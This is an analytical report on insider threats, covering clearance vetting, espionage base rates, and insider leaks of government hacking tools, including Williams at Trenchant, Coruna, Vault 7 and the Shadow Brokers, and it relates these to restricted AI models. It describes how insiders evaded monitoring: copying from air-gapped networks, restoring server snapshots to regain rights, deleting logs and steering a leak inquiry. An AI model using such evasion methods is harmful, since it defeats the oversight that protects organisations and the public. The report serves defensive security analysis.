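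The three main clearance levels are Confidential, Secret and Top Secret. Intelligence agencies often add a polygraph test, which records breathing, pulse and sweating while a person answers questions.

The *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) estimates that about 80 per cent of workers going through federal vetting start work before the final decision, after quicker checks such as fingerprints. The report comes from the Performance Accountability Council, which oversees vetting reform across the government. The estimate also covers jobs without clearances and is based on incomplete data from agencies.

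### From periodic checks to continuous vetting

The government used to repeat the investigation every 5, 10 or 15 years, depending on the clearance level. In between, it relied on clearance holders to report their own arrests, debts and foreign contacts, and on colleagues to report anything worrying. Someone who ran into serious personal trouble a year after a Top Secret investigation might not be investigated again for another four years.

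Continuous vetting replaces the long gap between investigations with automated checks of criminal, financial, terrorism and public records, according to USFCR's *Security Clearance Levels Explained*. One component, Rap Back, notifies the government when police arrest someone enrolled in it. In February, the DCSA (2026), the Defense Department agency that carries out most federal background investigations, announced that it was extending Rap Back to the wider contractor workforce.

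DCSA stopped offering periodic reinvestigations at the end of June 2026, with a few exceptions, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026). A presidential order still requires them, but *Trusted Workforce 2.0 and NBIS* explains that enrolment in continuous vetting now counts as compliance.

A faster alert helps only if someone acts on it. The number of alerts waiting for a fuller investigation rose from 9,000 to 27,000 in a single quarter of 2026, and the Performance Accountability Council rated its own progress on managing risk as "Poor". GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025) reports that DCSA could not tell Congress's auditors how long it takes to remove someone's access after an alert that suggests an imminent threat, because its computer systems do not record this.

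Both methods depend on records, and a careful spy creates few. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017), a study for the Defense Personnel and Security Research Center, describes the case of Benjamin Bishop, a contractor with a Top Secret clearance at the US Pacific Command. Bishop passed secrets to a Chinese graduate student with whom he was having an affair. Clearance holders must disclose such contacts, so he listed her under a masculine version of her name.

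Financial checks can also miss people who spy for reasons other than money. Of the Americans in Herbig's study who began spying after 1989, 68 per cent received no payment. Some were arrested before anyone could pay them, but money was a motive for only 28 per cent. A credit report would reveal little about someone like Gwendolyn Myers, who helped her husband spy for Cuba for three decades because she admired Fidel Castro.

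### A base rate for espionage

A base rate is how often an event happens in a known population over a known time. Here the event is a clearance holder starting to spy or leak, and the unit is the person-year, one person holding a clearance for one year. The calculation is

known offenders ÷ (number of years × average number of clearance holders).

The numerator comes from Herbig's database of 209 Americans who committed espionage or related offences, including leaks to the press, illegal exports of military technology and attempts that ended in an FBI sting. Of these, 138 had a clearance when they began, 62 had none, and the status of nine is unknown.

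The denominator, the number of clearance holders, is much less certain because no official total existed before 2010. In 2009 the Federation of American Scientists estimated it at roughly 2.5 million. Later official counts were far higher, peaking at 5.1 million in 2013, according to the Federation's *Security-Cleared Population Continues to Shrink*.

Eligibility also differs from access. ODNI's *Fiscal Year 2019 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations* (2020), from the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies, counted 4,243,937 people eligible for a clearance in October 2019. Only 2,949,756 of them had been given access to classified information. Averages of 2.5 million and 4.5 million are therefore reasonable bounds. Using the larger average, the rate for the whole period is 138 ÷ (69 × 4.5 million), or 0.44 per million person-years.

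| When they began | Years | Known offenders with a clearance | Rate per million person-years, 4.5 million holders | Rate per million person-years, 2.5 million holders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1947–1979 | 33 | 51 | 0.34 | 0.62 |
| 1980–1989 | 10 | 50 | 1.11 | 2.00 |
| 1990–2015 | 26 | 37 | 0.32 | 0.57 |
| Whole period | 69 | 138 | 0.44 | 0.80 |

The rate in the 1980s was about three and a half times the rate afterwards. Herbig links the rise to an influx of young servicemen who wanted quick money and were often bad at spying. The FBI and others intercepted 39 per cent of that decade's offenders before they passed anything on. The rate can therefore change several-fold over time, even among people who have passed the same kind of vetting.

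More accurate counts of people with clearances could hardly change the estimated rate of betrayal by more than a factor of two, even though the official counts are poor. GAO found that five of seven agencies gave different answers when they had to report the number twice on the same form. The larger uncertainty is in the count of spies, because nobody knows how many are missing from it.

### Prosecutions since 2015

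Herbig's count stops in 2015, but court cases make it possible to apply her method to a later year. At least five clearance holders whom US courts have since convicted began in 2022:

- Jinchao Wei, a sailor who sold information about Navy ships to a Chinese intelligence officer. A jury convicted him in August 2025, and a judge sentenced him in January 2026 to more than 16 years.
- Korbein Schultz, an Army intelligence analyst who sold documents to a contact in China and received a seven-year sentence in April 2025.
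- Michael Schena, a State Department employee who sent secrets to people he had met online and received four years in September 2025.
- David Slater, a retired Army officer working for the Air Force, who shared secrets about the war in Ukraine on a foreign dating site and pleaded guilty in July 2025.
- Jack Teixeira, an airman who posted intelligence reports on Discord.

Five people out of 4.2 million is 1.2 per million, two to four times the rate for 1990–2015. This comparison exaggerates any increase, because 2022 stands out for the number of cases that later came to light. But the Defense Department had enrolled its cleared workforce in continuous vetting by late 2021, which suggests that the rate has not fallen to zero under such vetting.

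In May 2025 the FBI arrested Nathan Laatsch, a computer specialist in the Defense Intelligence Agency's insider-threat division, on a charge of trying to give secrets to a friendly government. The count of five leaves out Peter Williams, who admitted in October 2025 to selling a defence contractor's hacking tools, because he is Australian and Herbig counted only Americans.

### What the count misses

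Herbig expects that other cases remain undiscovered or secret. The true rate for the whole period is about 0.9 to 1.6 per million if the authorities catch half of all offenders, and 4 to 8 per million if they catch one in ten. No evidence establishes which assumption is more accurate, but espionage is rare even at the higher rate.

Slow detection hides some cases for decades. Marta Velazquez became a Cuban agent in 1983 and recruited Ana Montes, who became the Defense Intelligence Agency's top Cuba analyst and spied for about 17 years. The FBI arrested Montes in 2001, but prosecutors did not unseal the charges against Velazquez until 2013. A researcher using public sources in 2012 would have missed Velazquez, who had become an agent 29 years earlier.

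For the same reason, Herbig's data may overstate how much spying careers have shortened. Of the offenders who began before 1980, 37 per cent spied for five years or more, compared with 18 per cent of those who began after 1989, a decline she calls heartening. But someone who began in 2012 could not have spied for five years by 2015, and the longest-running spies of the 1990s and 2000s may still be undiscovered. Some of the decline is probably real, but the data cannot show how much.

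The lag also affects how many spies are active at once. The database implies two new known offenders with clearances a year. If they spied for five years on average, about ten would be active at any time. If the authorities caught only one in ten, the number would be nearer 100.

Espionage is just one kind of betrayal, and the most serious. The official US definition of insider risk, quoted in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026), includes harm that people do "wittingly or unwittingly". Lesser breaches are far more common. *GAO Urges DOD To Boost Risk Management At Agency* (Lotshaw, 2026) reports that DCSA documented more than 800 security violations among defence contractors in one fiscal year. About a million contractors were eligible for clearances in 2019, which implies roughly 800 violations per million contractors a year, around a thousand times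 the rate of known espionage. Most were presumably mistakes, and a single violation may involve several people or nobody in particular. The rate at which contractors lend logins to friends would fall somewhere between these two figures.

Some features of the database could instead inflate the count. Of the offenders who began after 1989, 28 per cent never passed anything on. In several cases, the only supposed foreign agent was an FBI employee. Robert Hoffman, a retired Navy submarine specialist, left secrets for a Russian contact whom the FBI had invented, and nobody can know whether he would have found a real one.

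People without clearances make up 43 per cent of the offenders who began after 1989. Of the 62 offenders without clearances over the whole period, 21 worked with someone who had access, which was the most common method. Another ten relied on what they remembered from an earlier job. Randy Jeffries, a messenger for a company that transcribed secret congressional testimony, took pages he was supposed to tear up. The company had an approved facility, but Jeffries had no clearance and had recently been through drug rehabilitation.

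Finally, the rate covers only people who passed vetting. It can't show how much espionage the vetting prevented, because there is no comparable group of unvetted people who received secrets. Vetting may keep out many would-be spies, or most applicants may be loyal anyway.

### Aldrich Ames

Aldrich Ames worked on Soviet counterintelligence at the CIA and began selling secrets to the KGB in April 1985. He identified nearly all the agency's important Soviet sources, and Moscow executed at least ten of them. The FBI arrested him in February 1994, almost nine years after he started.

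Ames received about $2.5 million and did little to hide it. In 1989 he paid $540,000 in cash for a house, on a salary of less than $70,000, and he drove a Jaguar to work. A colleague reported the spending that year. Ames's explanation was that his Colombian wife came from a rich family, and the CIA was slow to check it. According to the Senate intelligence committee's 1994 report on the case, the inquiry lapsed for a time when its investigator left for a training course.

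He also passed polygraph tests in 1986 and 1991. The 1991 examiners did not have complete information about his finances, which made it harder for them to challenge his answers.

Polygraphs do sometimes help catch spies. Another CIA officer, Jim Nicholson, began selling secrets to Russia in June 1994 and did not pass a routine test in October 1995. According to Herbig, this prompted an investigation, and the FBI arrested him 13 months later. But spies can prepare for the test, as Montes and Velazquez did when Cuban intelligence gave them practice tests before they began their careers in Washington.

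Any test for something so rare is prone to flag far more innocent people than spies. In 2003 the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, imagined 10,000 employees of whom ten were spies. A polygraph sensitive enough to catch eight of the spies would also flag about 1,600 innocent people. Their employer would have to investigate some 200 employees for each spy it found, and two spies would still pass. At the rates in the table above, real spies are far rarer than one in a thousand, so there would be many more false alarms for each spy caught.

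Ames's unexplained wealth was a better clue than the polygraph because the CIA could have checked it against bank records. Continuous vetting would probably flag someone like him sooner today, if the money passed through monitored accounts.

### Edward Snowden

The warning signs were much fainter with Edward Snowden, who worked for private contractors at a National Security Agency (NSA) site in Hawaii. Snowden objected to the agency's mass surveillance and gave a large collection of its files to journalists, who began publishing in June 2013. The House intelligence committee later said he had removed 1.5 million documents, but journalists have published only a small fraction of that number.

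Much of Snowden's access came from working as a systems administrator. Administrators routinely open other people's folders and move large numbers of files, so copying looks less suspicious when they do it than when an ordinary analyst does. According to a 2014 NSA memo, a colleague also typed a password at Snowden's computer, which captured it without the colleague's knowledge. Snowden has denied tricking co-workers out of their passwords.

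The Wall Street Journal reported in 2013 that a government review had faulted Snowden's most recent clearance reinvestigation, partly because the investigators had learned little from anyone except his mother and girlfriend. A more thorough one might have found more, but Snowden had no secret income or foreign paymaster at the time, and political disapproval of surveillance is common and legal. Many people regard him as a whistleblower, and in 2020 a federal appeals court held that the telephone-records programme he exposed had been unlawful.

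The NSA could more easily have limited what one administrator could copy than predicted what Snowden would do. A background check decides whether a person gets access, but it doesn't limit what they can take, which mattered more in Snowden's case.

### Jack Teixeira

Jack Teixeira held a Top Secret clearance in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, where he maintained computer systems for an intelligence unit. From 2022 he shared secrets, many about the war in Ukraine, with friends on Discord, the chat service the Mythos group also used. He was in his early twenties and seems mainly to have wanted to impress them. The FBI arrested him in April 2023, after documents he leaked had spread to larger forums and reporters had noticed them. He pleaded guilty and received 15 years in prison.

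Teixeira kept his access even though people around him had seen him misuse it. In September 2022, superiors caught him taking notes on classified intelligence and told him to stop. The next month they ordered him to stop "deep dives" into intelligence he did not need for his job. In early 2023, a colleague saw him looking at such material again.

The Air Force inspector general's December 2023 report described up to four such incidents. It found that some members of the unit had deliberately withheld some of what they knew from security officials, partly because they feared the officials would overreact. The Air Force disciplined 15 people.

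Automated record checks would not have detected Teixeira's offences, which produced no arrest, debt or foreign payment. His supervisors had the useful evidence, some in memos and some only in memory. If one of them had reported all of it in September 2022, the Air Force could have ended the leak about seven months earlier. His background file also showed that his school had suspended him in 2018 over remarks about weapons, a warning sign that investigators knew about when he got his clearance.

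### Bruce Ivins and the anthrax letters

In September and October 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to news organisations and two US senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, who developed anthrax vaccines at an Army laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland and had helped to analyse one of the letters. Ivins died by suicide in July 2008 as prosecutors were preparing charges, so no court heard the case.

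Ivins had a long psychiatric history. A panel of experts who reviewed his medical records with a federal court's permission reported in 2011 that he had stalked and burgled members of a sorority. In 2000 he had told a counsellor about a plan to poison someone. The panel concluded that this history should have disqualified him from working with anthrax, and that the Army could have discovered much of it by following up on what was in his records. It also warned against treating mental illness itself as a sign of danger. That warning is sensible because most people with psychiatric problems never hurt anyone, and they may avoid treatment if it threatens their job.

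The scientific evidence against Ivins is weaker than the FBI first implied. Investigators found four distinctive genetic mutations in the anthrax from the letters, then tested more than 1,000 samples from laboratories that held the same strain. Eight samples had all four mutations, and the FBI traced all eight to RMR-1029, a flask that Ivins kept.

A National Research Council committee reviewed this work in 2011 and found the genetic evidence consistent with the flask being the source but not enough to prove it. The same mutations might have arisen separately in another culture, and the FBI had not done enough to rule this out. In 2014 Congress's auditors added that the FBI had not properly established how reliable its genetic tests were or how uncertain the match was.

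Even a perfect match would identify only a flask, and more than 100 people had potential access to material from it. To narrow the list of suspects, the FBI relied on circumstantial evidence such as Ivins's unusual late nights in the laboratory just before the letters were mailed. Some former colleagues have argued that he could not have produced so many spores there without anyone noticing. The other evidence makes Ivins the most likely known suspect, but he is a less certain example of insider betrayal than Ames, Snowden or Teixeira, who all admitted what they did.

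### People approved to handle dangerous pathogens

The US Federal Select Agent Program regulates laboratories that hold anthrax and other dangerous pathogens and toxins. As in a verified access tier, the laboratory registers and individual staff then need approval. Unlike the AI developers, the government checks each of them. The FBI searches for legal bars such as a serious criminal record, unlawful drug use or a past committal to a mental institution. Since 2012, laboratories that hold the most dangerous agents have also had to judge whether each person is suitable and keep watching for changes.

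In its report for 2024, the Federal Select Agent Program counted 8,902 people with active approvals and 18 who were denied access. Laboratories reported no thefts and nine losses. They recovered one of the missing items, and the other eight were record-keeping errors. For 2018, a government report quoted by Judicial Watch recorded no thefts and eight losses, none of which the FBI linked to a crime.

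In a group this small, a year with no thefts is only weak evidence that the theft rate is low. When an event does not occur in n trials, a standard rule puts the upper limit of the 95 per cent confidence interval at about 3 ÷ n. For 8,902 people over one year, that is about 1 in 3,000, or 337 per million. The record for 2024 is therefore compatible with a theft rate anywhere from zero to hundreds of times the rate of known espionage.

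Pathogen theft is also easy to miss. A thief can take a droplet from a flask and grow more elsewhere, and the inventory will still show one flask. If Ivins did send the letters, he used material he was entitled to have, and an inventory check would not have exposed him. The same weakness affects any programme in which an approved person can copy or use something without removing it.

### Why organisations miss insiders

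In *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, the nuclear security scholars Bunn and Sagan (2014) tried to explain why well-guarded organisations keep making these mistakes. They write that insiders committed or helped commit every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known.

They explain this through ten assumptions that organisations should avoid. Managers tend to believe that serious betrayal happens only in other organisations, that background checks have solved the problem, and that somebody will recognise and report warning signs. They forget that insiders know the security measures and can work around them, that staff skip inconvenient rules, and that several insiders may conspire. They rely too heavily on a single safeguard. They also underestimate the risk from disgruntled employees and honest mistakes, and focus so much on prevention that they neglect to limit the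 damage when it fails.

Ordinary incentives lie behind many of these errors. Supervisors usually face no consequences for staying silent, but reporting a colleague may lose them a friend, a skilled worker and several days to paperwork, and the colleague nearly always turns out to be harmless.

The warning about background checks fits all four cases, since each man had official approval when he acted. The warning about red flags fits three, because the CIA knew about Ames's spending, Teixeira's superiors knew about his searches, and Ivins's problems were in his medical records. Teixeira's case is the best test of the warnings because it came nine years after the guide. Ivins's case is a poor test because the project behind the guide included a study of him (Bunn and Sagan, 2018, *A Worst Practices Guide to Preventing Leaks, Attacks, Theft, and Sabotage*).

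Snowden fits less well. He knew how to work around the NSA's controls, which is on the list, but few colleagues saw anything they could reasonably have reported, so better reporting would probably not have stopped him. The four cases also do not strongly support the warning about conspiracies. Ames's wife knew about his spying and went to prison for her part in it, but the other three apparently acted alone. The 21 accomplices in Herbig's data are better evidence that insiders cooperate.

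A bigger problem is that the guide draws its lessons from failures. After a betrayal, investigators search the offender's past and nearly always find something odd, but they do not search the pasts of thousands of loyal colleagues who also had debts, quarrels or unhappy marriages. Without that comparison, nobody can say how well a red flag predicts betrayal.

Continuous vetting has produced 27,000 alerts that still await investigation. Even if both of the new offenders who come to light in a typical year were among them, investigators would have to work through 13,500 alerts for each offender. Many of the alerts deserve attention for other reasons, such as drink-driving or unpaid taxes, but a supervisor who assumes that a worrying colleague is not a spy will almost always be right.

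But some warnings are much more informative than others. Debts and divorces are common among loyal employees. Far fewer people pay cash for a house worth eight times their salary, or keep reading intelligence reports after being ordered twice to stop. The employer could have checked both of these without guessing at anyone's character.

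## How do hacking tools made for governments leak?

In most of the known cases, an employee or contractor copied the tools, and the organisation that lost them found out from somebody else. Intelligence agencies and their suppliers build these tools around exploits, the most valuable of which use a zero-day, a software flaw unknown to those who could fix it. The tools are a closer precedent for restricted cyber models than ordinary secrets, because a thief can use them directly to break into computers. The case with the fullest public record is that of Peter Williams, who sold some of these tools to a Russian broker while he rose to run the company that made them for the US government and its allies.

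### Peter Williams and Operation Zero

Williams worked for the Australian Signals Directorate, his country's electronic intelligence agency, before he moved to the private sector. By 2016 he was at one of two Australian firms that the American defence contractor L3Harris later bought and merged into a unit called Trenchant. Its staff look for flaws in phones, browsers and other software and write exploits for them. Trenchant sells the results to the United States and a few close allies.

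In April 2022 Williams opened an encrypted email account under the name John Taylor and contacted Operation Zero, a Russian company that buys and resells exploits. Its owner openly sought customers outside NATO, including foreign intelligence agencies, according to The Record. Prosecutors said Williams chose this buyer because it paid the most.

The first contract was worth $240,000 in cryptocurrency, according to *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything*, in the journalist Kim Zetter's newsletter Zero Day. Operation Zero promised further payments once it confirmed that the exploit worked, and again if Williams supplied updates. An exploit can stop working when the software's maker fixes the flaw, so buyers want sellers who can update it. Under one contract, Williams agreed to provide at least three months of support at $10,000 a month. In December 2023, he agreed to sell a second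 tool for $2 million, shortly after Operation Zero advertised prices of up to $20 million for some phone exploits.

Trenchant kept its code on an air-gapped network, meaning one with no connection to the internet. An outside hacker would have needed to defeat the air gap, but Williams copied files onto a portable hard drive at the Washington and Sydney offices and carried it out. He had "super user" rights on the network, which let him see all its data, activity and logs. He moved the files to a personal computer, removed anything that pointed to him or Trenchant, and sent them to the broker.

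### The inquiry he supervised

Trenchant made Williams general manager in October 2024. That month, the FBI warned the company that a foreign broker had some of its code. Trenchant confirmed that a broker outside the United States was selling part of one of its products and opened an internal inquiry in which Williams supervised the investigator.

The inquiry found no breach of the secure network, except that a former employee had once improperly used an air-gapped device to reach the internet, according to a court document described in Zero Day's *Former Trenchant Exec Sold Stolen Code to Russian Buyer* (2025). The finding may have been correct, since nobody had broken in from outside. But the investigator reported to Williams and was therefore poorly placed to ask whether Williams had copied the files himself.

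In February 2025 Trenchant called one of its developers to the London office for what he thought was a team-building exercise. There, Williams told him by video call that the company suspected him of working for another firm and was suspending him. Trenchant later dismissed him. Colleagues told him that the company actually suspected him of stealing exploits for Google's Chrome browser. He told TechCrunch that he worked only on iPhone exploits and had no access to Chrome exploits.

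Prosecutors said that Williams stood by while the developer was blamed. Zetter suggests that he may have deliberately directed suspicion at the developer, though the evidence for this is mostly the timing. Uren (2025), in *Peter Williams, Ex-ASD, Pleads Guilty to Selling Eight Exploits to Russia*, also points out that Williams both ran the leak inquiry and fired the developer. A junior employee who suspected Williams would have had to report him to someone more senior, because Williams himself was in charge of hearing such accusations.

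The FBI had started its own investigation in November 2024, and its agents also asked Williams for help. On 2 July 2025 he told them that the easiest way to steal code from the air-gapped network without setting off an alarm was to copy it to a phone or external drive, which was how he had done it.

Days earlier, he had delivered an eighth tool to Operation Zero under a $500,000 contract. The Justice Department's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* reports that his transactions with the broker continued even after the FBI interviewed him. Zetter's chronology places the last known delivery before the July interview, so the later transactions may have been payments. Williams moved the first instalment into his bank account in August and was expecting two more.

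Williams also knew that the tools had spread beyond his buyer, because he recognised code that he had written and sold to Operation Zero in use by a South Korean broker. He later sold the Russians at least one more tool.

On 6 August 2025, FBI agents interviewed him again. After about an hour, they showed him his contracts, payment receipts and anonymous email accounts, and he confessed. He pleaded guilty in October to two counts of stealing trade secrets. In February 2026, a judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison, less than the nine years prosecutors had asked for.

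### What the theft was worth

The eight contracts were worth up to $4 million to Williams, and he received about $1.3 million of it. His family told the court that he was depressed, exhausted and under financial pressure. Prosecutors replied that Trenchant had paid him more than $2.25 million over the same period. He spent over $715,000 on holidays, and prosecutors blamed any money trouble on his taste for luxury.

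Williams's spending resembles that of Aldrich Ames, the CIA officer who paid cash for a house worth about eight times his salary. But Williams's $1.5 million house in Washington cost only about twice what he earned in 2024, and he borrowed most of the money. The kind of financial check that should have exposed Ames would have been less useful against an executive who could plausibly afford what he bought.

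The usual estimate of the loss is $35 million, which CyberScoop's *Ex-L3Harris executive sentenced to 87 months in prison for selling zero-day exploits* attributes to the Justice Department. The figure seems to have come from Williams, who told the FBI during the investigation that two of the eight tools were worth about that much. Prosecutors later used his estimate against him. The judge ordered him to pay his former employers $10 million on top of the $1.3 million he had already agreed to pay, Zero Day reported. Trenchant's own evidence about its losses is sealed.

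None of these sums measures harm to the people whom Operation Zero's customers hacked. On the day of the sentencing, the US Treasury sanctioned Operation Zero under a law against intellectual-property theft that had not been used before, according to Baker McKenzie's *US Sanctions Russian Zero Day Exploit Broker for Theft of Trade Secrets* (2026). The Treasury said the broker had sold the stolen tools to "at least one unauthorized user" (quoted in MeriTalk's *Treasury Sanctions Russian Exploit Broker Operation Zero*), but it did not publicly identify that user's targets.

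Williams's lawyer argued that the tools were commercial products, not classified ones, and that his client had picked those least likely to cause harm. Prosecutors said the tools could have opened millions of devices to attack. Outsiders cannot judge how harmful the tools were because the government has never disclosed which software the exploits attacked. But Williams had no control over what buyers did with the tools after the sale, and he knew this once he had seen his code in South Korea.

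The case led some activists to question the role of private firms in developing exploits. Uren defends that role because many agencies need exploits but are too small to write them, and the NSA is reluctant to share its own with agencies that might expose them through careless use. He expects governments to demand stricter personnel security from suppliers instead. That is reasonable, but Williams had spent years in intelligence work and would presumably have looked like an excellent candidate. Trenchant could have made his thefts harder by having someone else review his network access and by giving the inquiry to someone who did not report to him.

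### How Coruna spread

Leaked tools can pass through several groups of users. In the clearest recent example, researchers watched Coruna, a kit for taking over iPhones, move from a spying operation to ordinary crime in less than a year.

The kit contains 23 exploits arranged in five chains, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026). Attackers need chains because one flaw rarely gives them control of a modern phone. When someone opens a web page carrying Coruna, its code first identifies the iPhone model and the version of iOS, Apple's operating system. It then picks an exploit that runs the attacker's code inside the browser. Further exploits break out of the browser's restrictions and take over the kernel, the core of the operating system. The attacker can then install a program that copies data from the phone.

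Each exploit works only on certain versions of iOS, so the kit includes many. Together they cover iOS 13.0 to 17.2.1, which Apple released between September 2019 and December 2023. The code stops if the phone is in Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that restricts features attackers often use.

In February 2025, Google captured parts of an iPhone exploit chain that a customer of an unnamed surveillance company was using. That summer, Google found the same framework hidden in many Ukrainian websites, where a suspected Russian espionage group delivered it only to selected iPhone users in a particular area. By the end of the year, a criminal group operating from China had put the complete kit on a very large set of fake finance and cryptocurrency websites, where it attacked any vulnerable iPhone that visited, in any location.

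The criminals added a program that searched notes and images for bank details and the recovery phrases that unlock cryptocurrency wallets. On one site they mistakenly deployed the developers' debugging version, which left the exploits and their code names readable. Google learned the name Coruna from it.

Apple had fixed the flaw behind Coruna's newest browser exploit in January 2024, more than a year before Google first saw it in use. The kit remained useful because many people do not update their phones, and criminals were still spreading it in November 2026. *MoldyRoost* (Roshan and Stein, 2026) describes an operation that bought online advertisements to lead people to Coruna and three other kits. Roshan and Stein tied more than 480 advertising domains to the operation and found targets in over 47 countries. On 16 November, other criminals used Coruna and a newer kit, DarkSword, to attack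 iPhone users visiting the websites of 178 organisations.

Nobody has published a good count of infected phones. Pogorelec (2026), in *An Instagram ad was all it took*, reports that a group using Coruna bought some of the web traffic sold by a network whose code ran on sites with a combined 135 million visits a month. That figure is a very loose upper limit on infections, since the group bought only part of the traffic and most visitors presumably had other devices or newer software.

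### The case for and against a link to Williams

The claim that Williams leaked Coruna depends on three others, each with weaker evidence than the one before: that Coruna is American, that Trenchant built it, and that Williams sold it.

Google found extensive comments in native English in Coruna's code. Nextgov's *Potential US-built hacking tools obtained by foreign spies and cybercriminals, research says* (2026) quotes Rocky Cole, a founder of the phone-security company iVerify, calling an American origin "a good bet, though certainly not a sure bet". Coruna is also connected to Operation Triangulation, a spying campaign that the Russian security company Kaspersky discovered on iPhones connected to its own office Wi-Fi. Russian officials blamed that campaign on the NSA.

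Coruna and Triangulation used two of the same flaws, but this alone proves little because full details of the flaws have been public for years. Kaspersky therefore compared the code, and its *Coruna* (2026) reports that one of the kit's five kernel exploits is an updated version of the Triangulation exploit and that the other four share its underlying code. Kaspersky is confident that the same author wrote the kernel exploits in both. This is good evidence that Coruna came from the developers of the Triangulation tools, though it doesn't independently establish who they were.

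The link to Trenchant comes from two former L3Harris employees with knowledge of the company's iPhone tools. They told TechCrunch anonymously that Trenchant had developed at least part of Coruna (quoted in Schneier on Security's *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked*, 2026). Neither the company nor the US government has publicly confirmed this.

Several facts then point to Williams. He had access to all of Trenchant's products and sold some to a broker whose clients include the Russian government, and a suspected Russian group later used Coruna. The dates also fit. Coruna checks for iOS 17.2 and for Apple chips released in late 2023, so its developers probably finished this version around December 2023. Williams was well into his thefts by then, and he signed the $2 million contract that month.

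But prosecutors have never named the tools he sold. The first known user of Coruna was a surveillance company's customer, and nobody has shown how the kit would have reached that customer from Operation Zero. The dismissed developer was suspected over Chrome exploits, so at least some of the missing tools may have had nothing to do with iPhones. The count of eight components isn't evidence either way, because Trenchant sold both single components and larger bundles, and one item could have contained a whole exploit chain.

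The kit could also have leaked through a legitimate customer who passed it on, another employee who stole it, or a target who captured it during an attack. Google says it is unclear how the kit spread and suspects "an active market for 'second hand' zero-day exploits". Given the former employees' account, Williams is the most plausible known source, but the public evidence is not strong enough to hold him responsible for the harm to Coruna's victims.

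### Joshua Schulte and Vault 7

A more thoroughly investigated theft took place at the CIA. On 7 March 2017 WikiLeaks began publishing a large collection of files about the agency's hacking tools under the name Vault 7. The source was Joshua Schulte, a software developer who had helped write such tools at the CIA's Center for Cyber Intelligence.

Schulte had quarrelled with a colleague and believed that managers had treated him unfairly. They moved him to another team and removed some of his administrator rights. According to prosecutors, on 20 April 2016 he restored a server to a snapshot from a few days earlier, when he still had those rights. They say he used the rights to copy backup files, then returned the server to its later state and deleted logs of what he had done. The CIA had removed his rights on the running system but had not made sure that he couldn't restore an earlier version.

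Schulte denied the theft. In 2020 a jury could not agree on the main charges, but a second jury convicted him in 2022. In February 2024 a judge sentenced him to 40 years in prison, a term that also covered his possession of child sexual abuse images.

A CIA task force examined the failure in an October 2017 report, and Senator Ron Wyden released a redacted version in 2020. The task force found that staff shared administrator passwords and the centre had no effective controls on removable drives. Most of the sensitive hacking tools were not kept separate from one another, and users kept access to old data indefinitely. It blamed a culture that put building new tools ahead of protecting existing ones.

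The agency also did not monitor users' activity on the system, and its server records were poor. The task force could only estimate that Schulte had taken between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes. It acknowledged that the CIA might still have been unaware of the loss if the thief had given the data to a foreign state and nobody had published it.

The leak cost the CIA hundreds of millions of dollars, according to prosecutors, because the agency had to assume that adversaries could now recognise its tools. The known damage to others was smaller, perhaps because the first releases were mostly documents, with little ready-to-use attack code. The network equipment maker Cisco found from the documents that more than 300 of its switch models had a serious flaw. WikiLeaks later published the source code of Hive, a CIA system for controlling infected computers, and in January 2023 researchers at the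 Chinese company Qihoo 360 reported a hacking program derived from it.

### Harold Martin's hoard

Harold Martin worked for a series of government contractors and for several years had access to the NSA's most sensitive hacking work. From the late 1990s until 2016, he took classified material home. FBI agents searched his Maryland property in August 2016 and found papers and storage devices in his house, a shed and his car. They seized about 50 terabytes of data, much of it unclassified. The Washington Post later quoted officials who believed he had more than three-quarters of the hacking tools belonging to the NSA's elite intrusion unit.

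Prosecutors never showed that Martin had given any of this to anyone. His lawyers described him as a compulsive hoarder who at first took work home to get better at his job. He pleaded guilty to retaining national defence information and received nine years in prison in July 2019.

The NSA learned about Martin from Kaspersky rather than through its own security checks, Politico reported in 2019. Kaspersky researchers had received odd messages from an anonymous Twitter account and connected it to Martin. They told the NSA even though the US government was already suspicious of Kaspersky, whose software it banned from federal computers in 2017.

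Martin last worked at the NSA through Booz Allen Hamilton, the contractor that had also employed Edward Snowden. After Snowden's disclosures in 2013, the agency tightened its controls on copying, but new controls on a network do little about material already taken from it. Martin kept his collection at home for another three years and added to it.

### The Shadow Brokers

The messages to Kaspersky arrived shortly before a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers announced on 13 August 2016 that it had hacking tools from the NSA. It posted some as proof and offered to auction the rest for bitcoin. Cisco and another equipment maker, Fortinet, confirmed that the samples exploited real flaws in their products. The auction attracted little money, and the group released more material over the following months.

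The coincidence made Martin an obvious suspect, but the Shadow Brokers kept posting while he was in jail, and prosecutors did not charge him with supplying them. Somebody could still have stolen the files from him earlier. Another NSA employee, Nghia Pho, had taken classified files home between 2010 and 2015 to work on them, and press reports said Russian hackers had obtained material from his computer. No public evidence ties those files to the Shadow Brokers either.

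In September 2016 Reuters reported that investigators were considering a different theory: that an NSA operative had carelessly left the tools on a remote computer about three years earlier, and Russian hackers had found them there. The newest files in the first batch dated from 2013, which fits this theory. A later batch fits less well because it included internal slides and spreadsheets, which an operative would have had little reason to put on a computer used for attacks. The source of the leak has still not been publicly established.

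Some NSA tools had reached a foreign group before the Shadow Brokers published them. The security company Symantec found in 2019 that Buckeye, a hacking group widely linked to China, had been using versions of them by March 2016. Symantec thought Buckeye might have rebuilt the tools after observing an NSA attack. If so, the tools leaked because the NSA used them, and no vetting of its staff would have prevented the leak.

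### From EternalBlue to WannaCry and NotPetya

The Shadow Brokers' most damaging release came on 14 April 2017 and included EternalBlue, an exploit for a flaw in the way Windows computers share files over a network. An attacker could make a vulnerable computer run their code by sending it specially constructed messages, without needing a password or a click from the victim. A program using EternalBlue could therefore infect one computer, then find and infect others.

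Former officials told the Washington Post that the NSA had used EternalBlue for more than five years. After the NSA realised that the exploit had leaked, it warned Microsoft, which released a patch on 14 March 2017, a month before the exploit was published. The patch protected computers against EternalBlue, but very many owners had not installed it.

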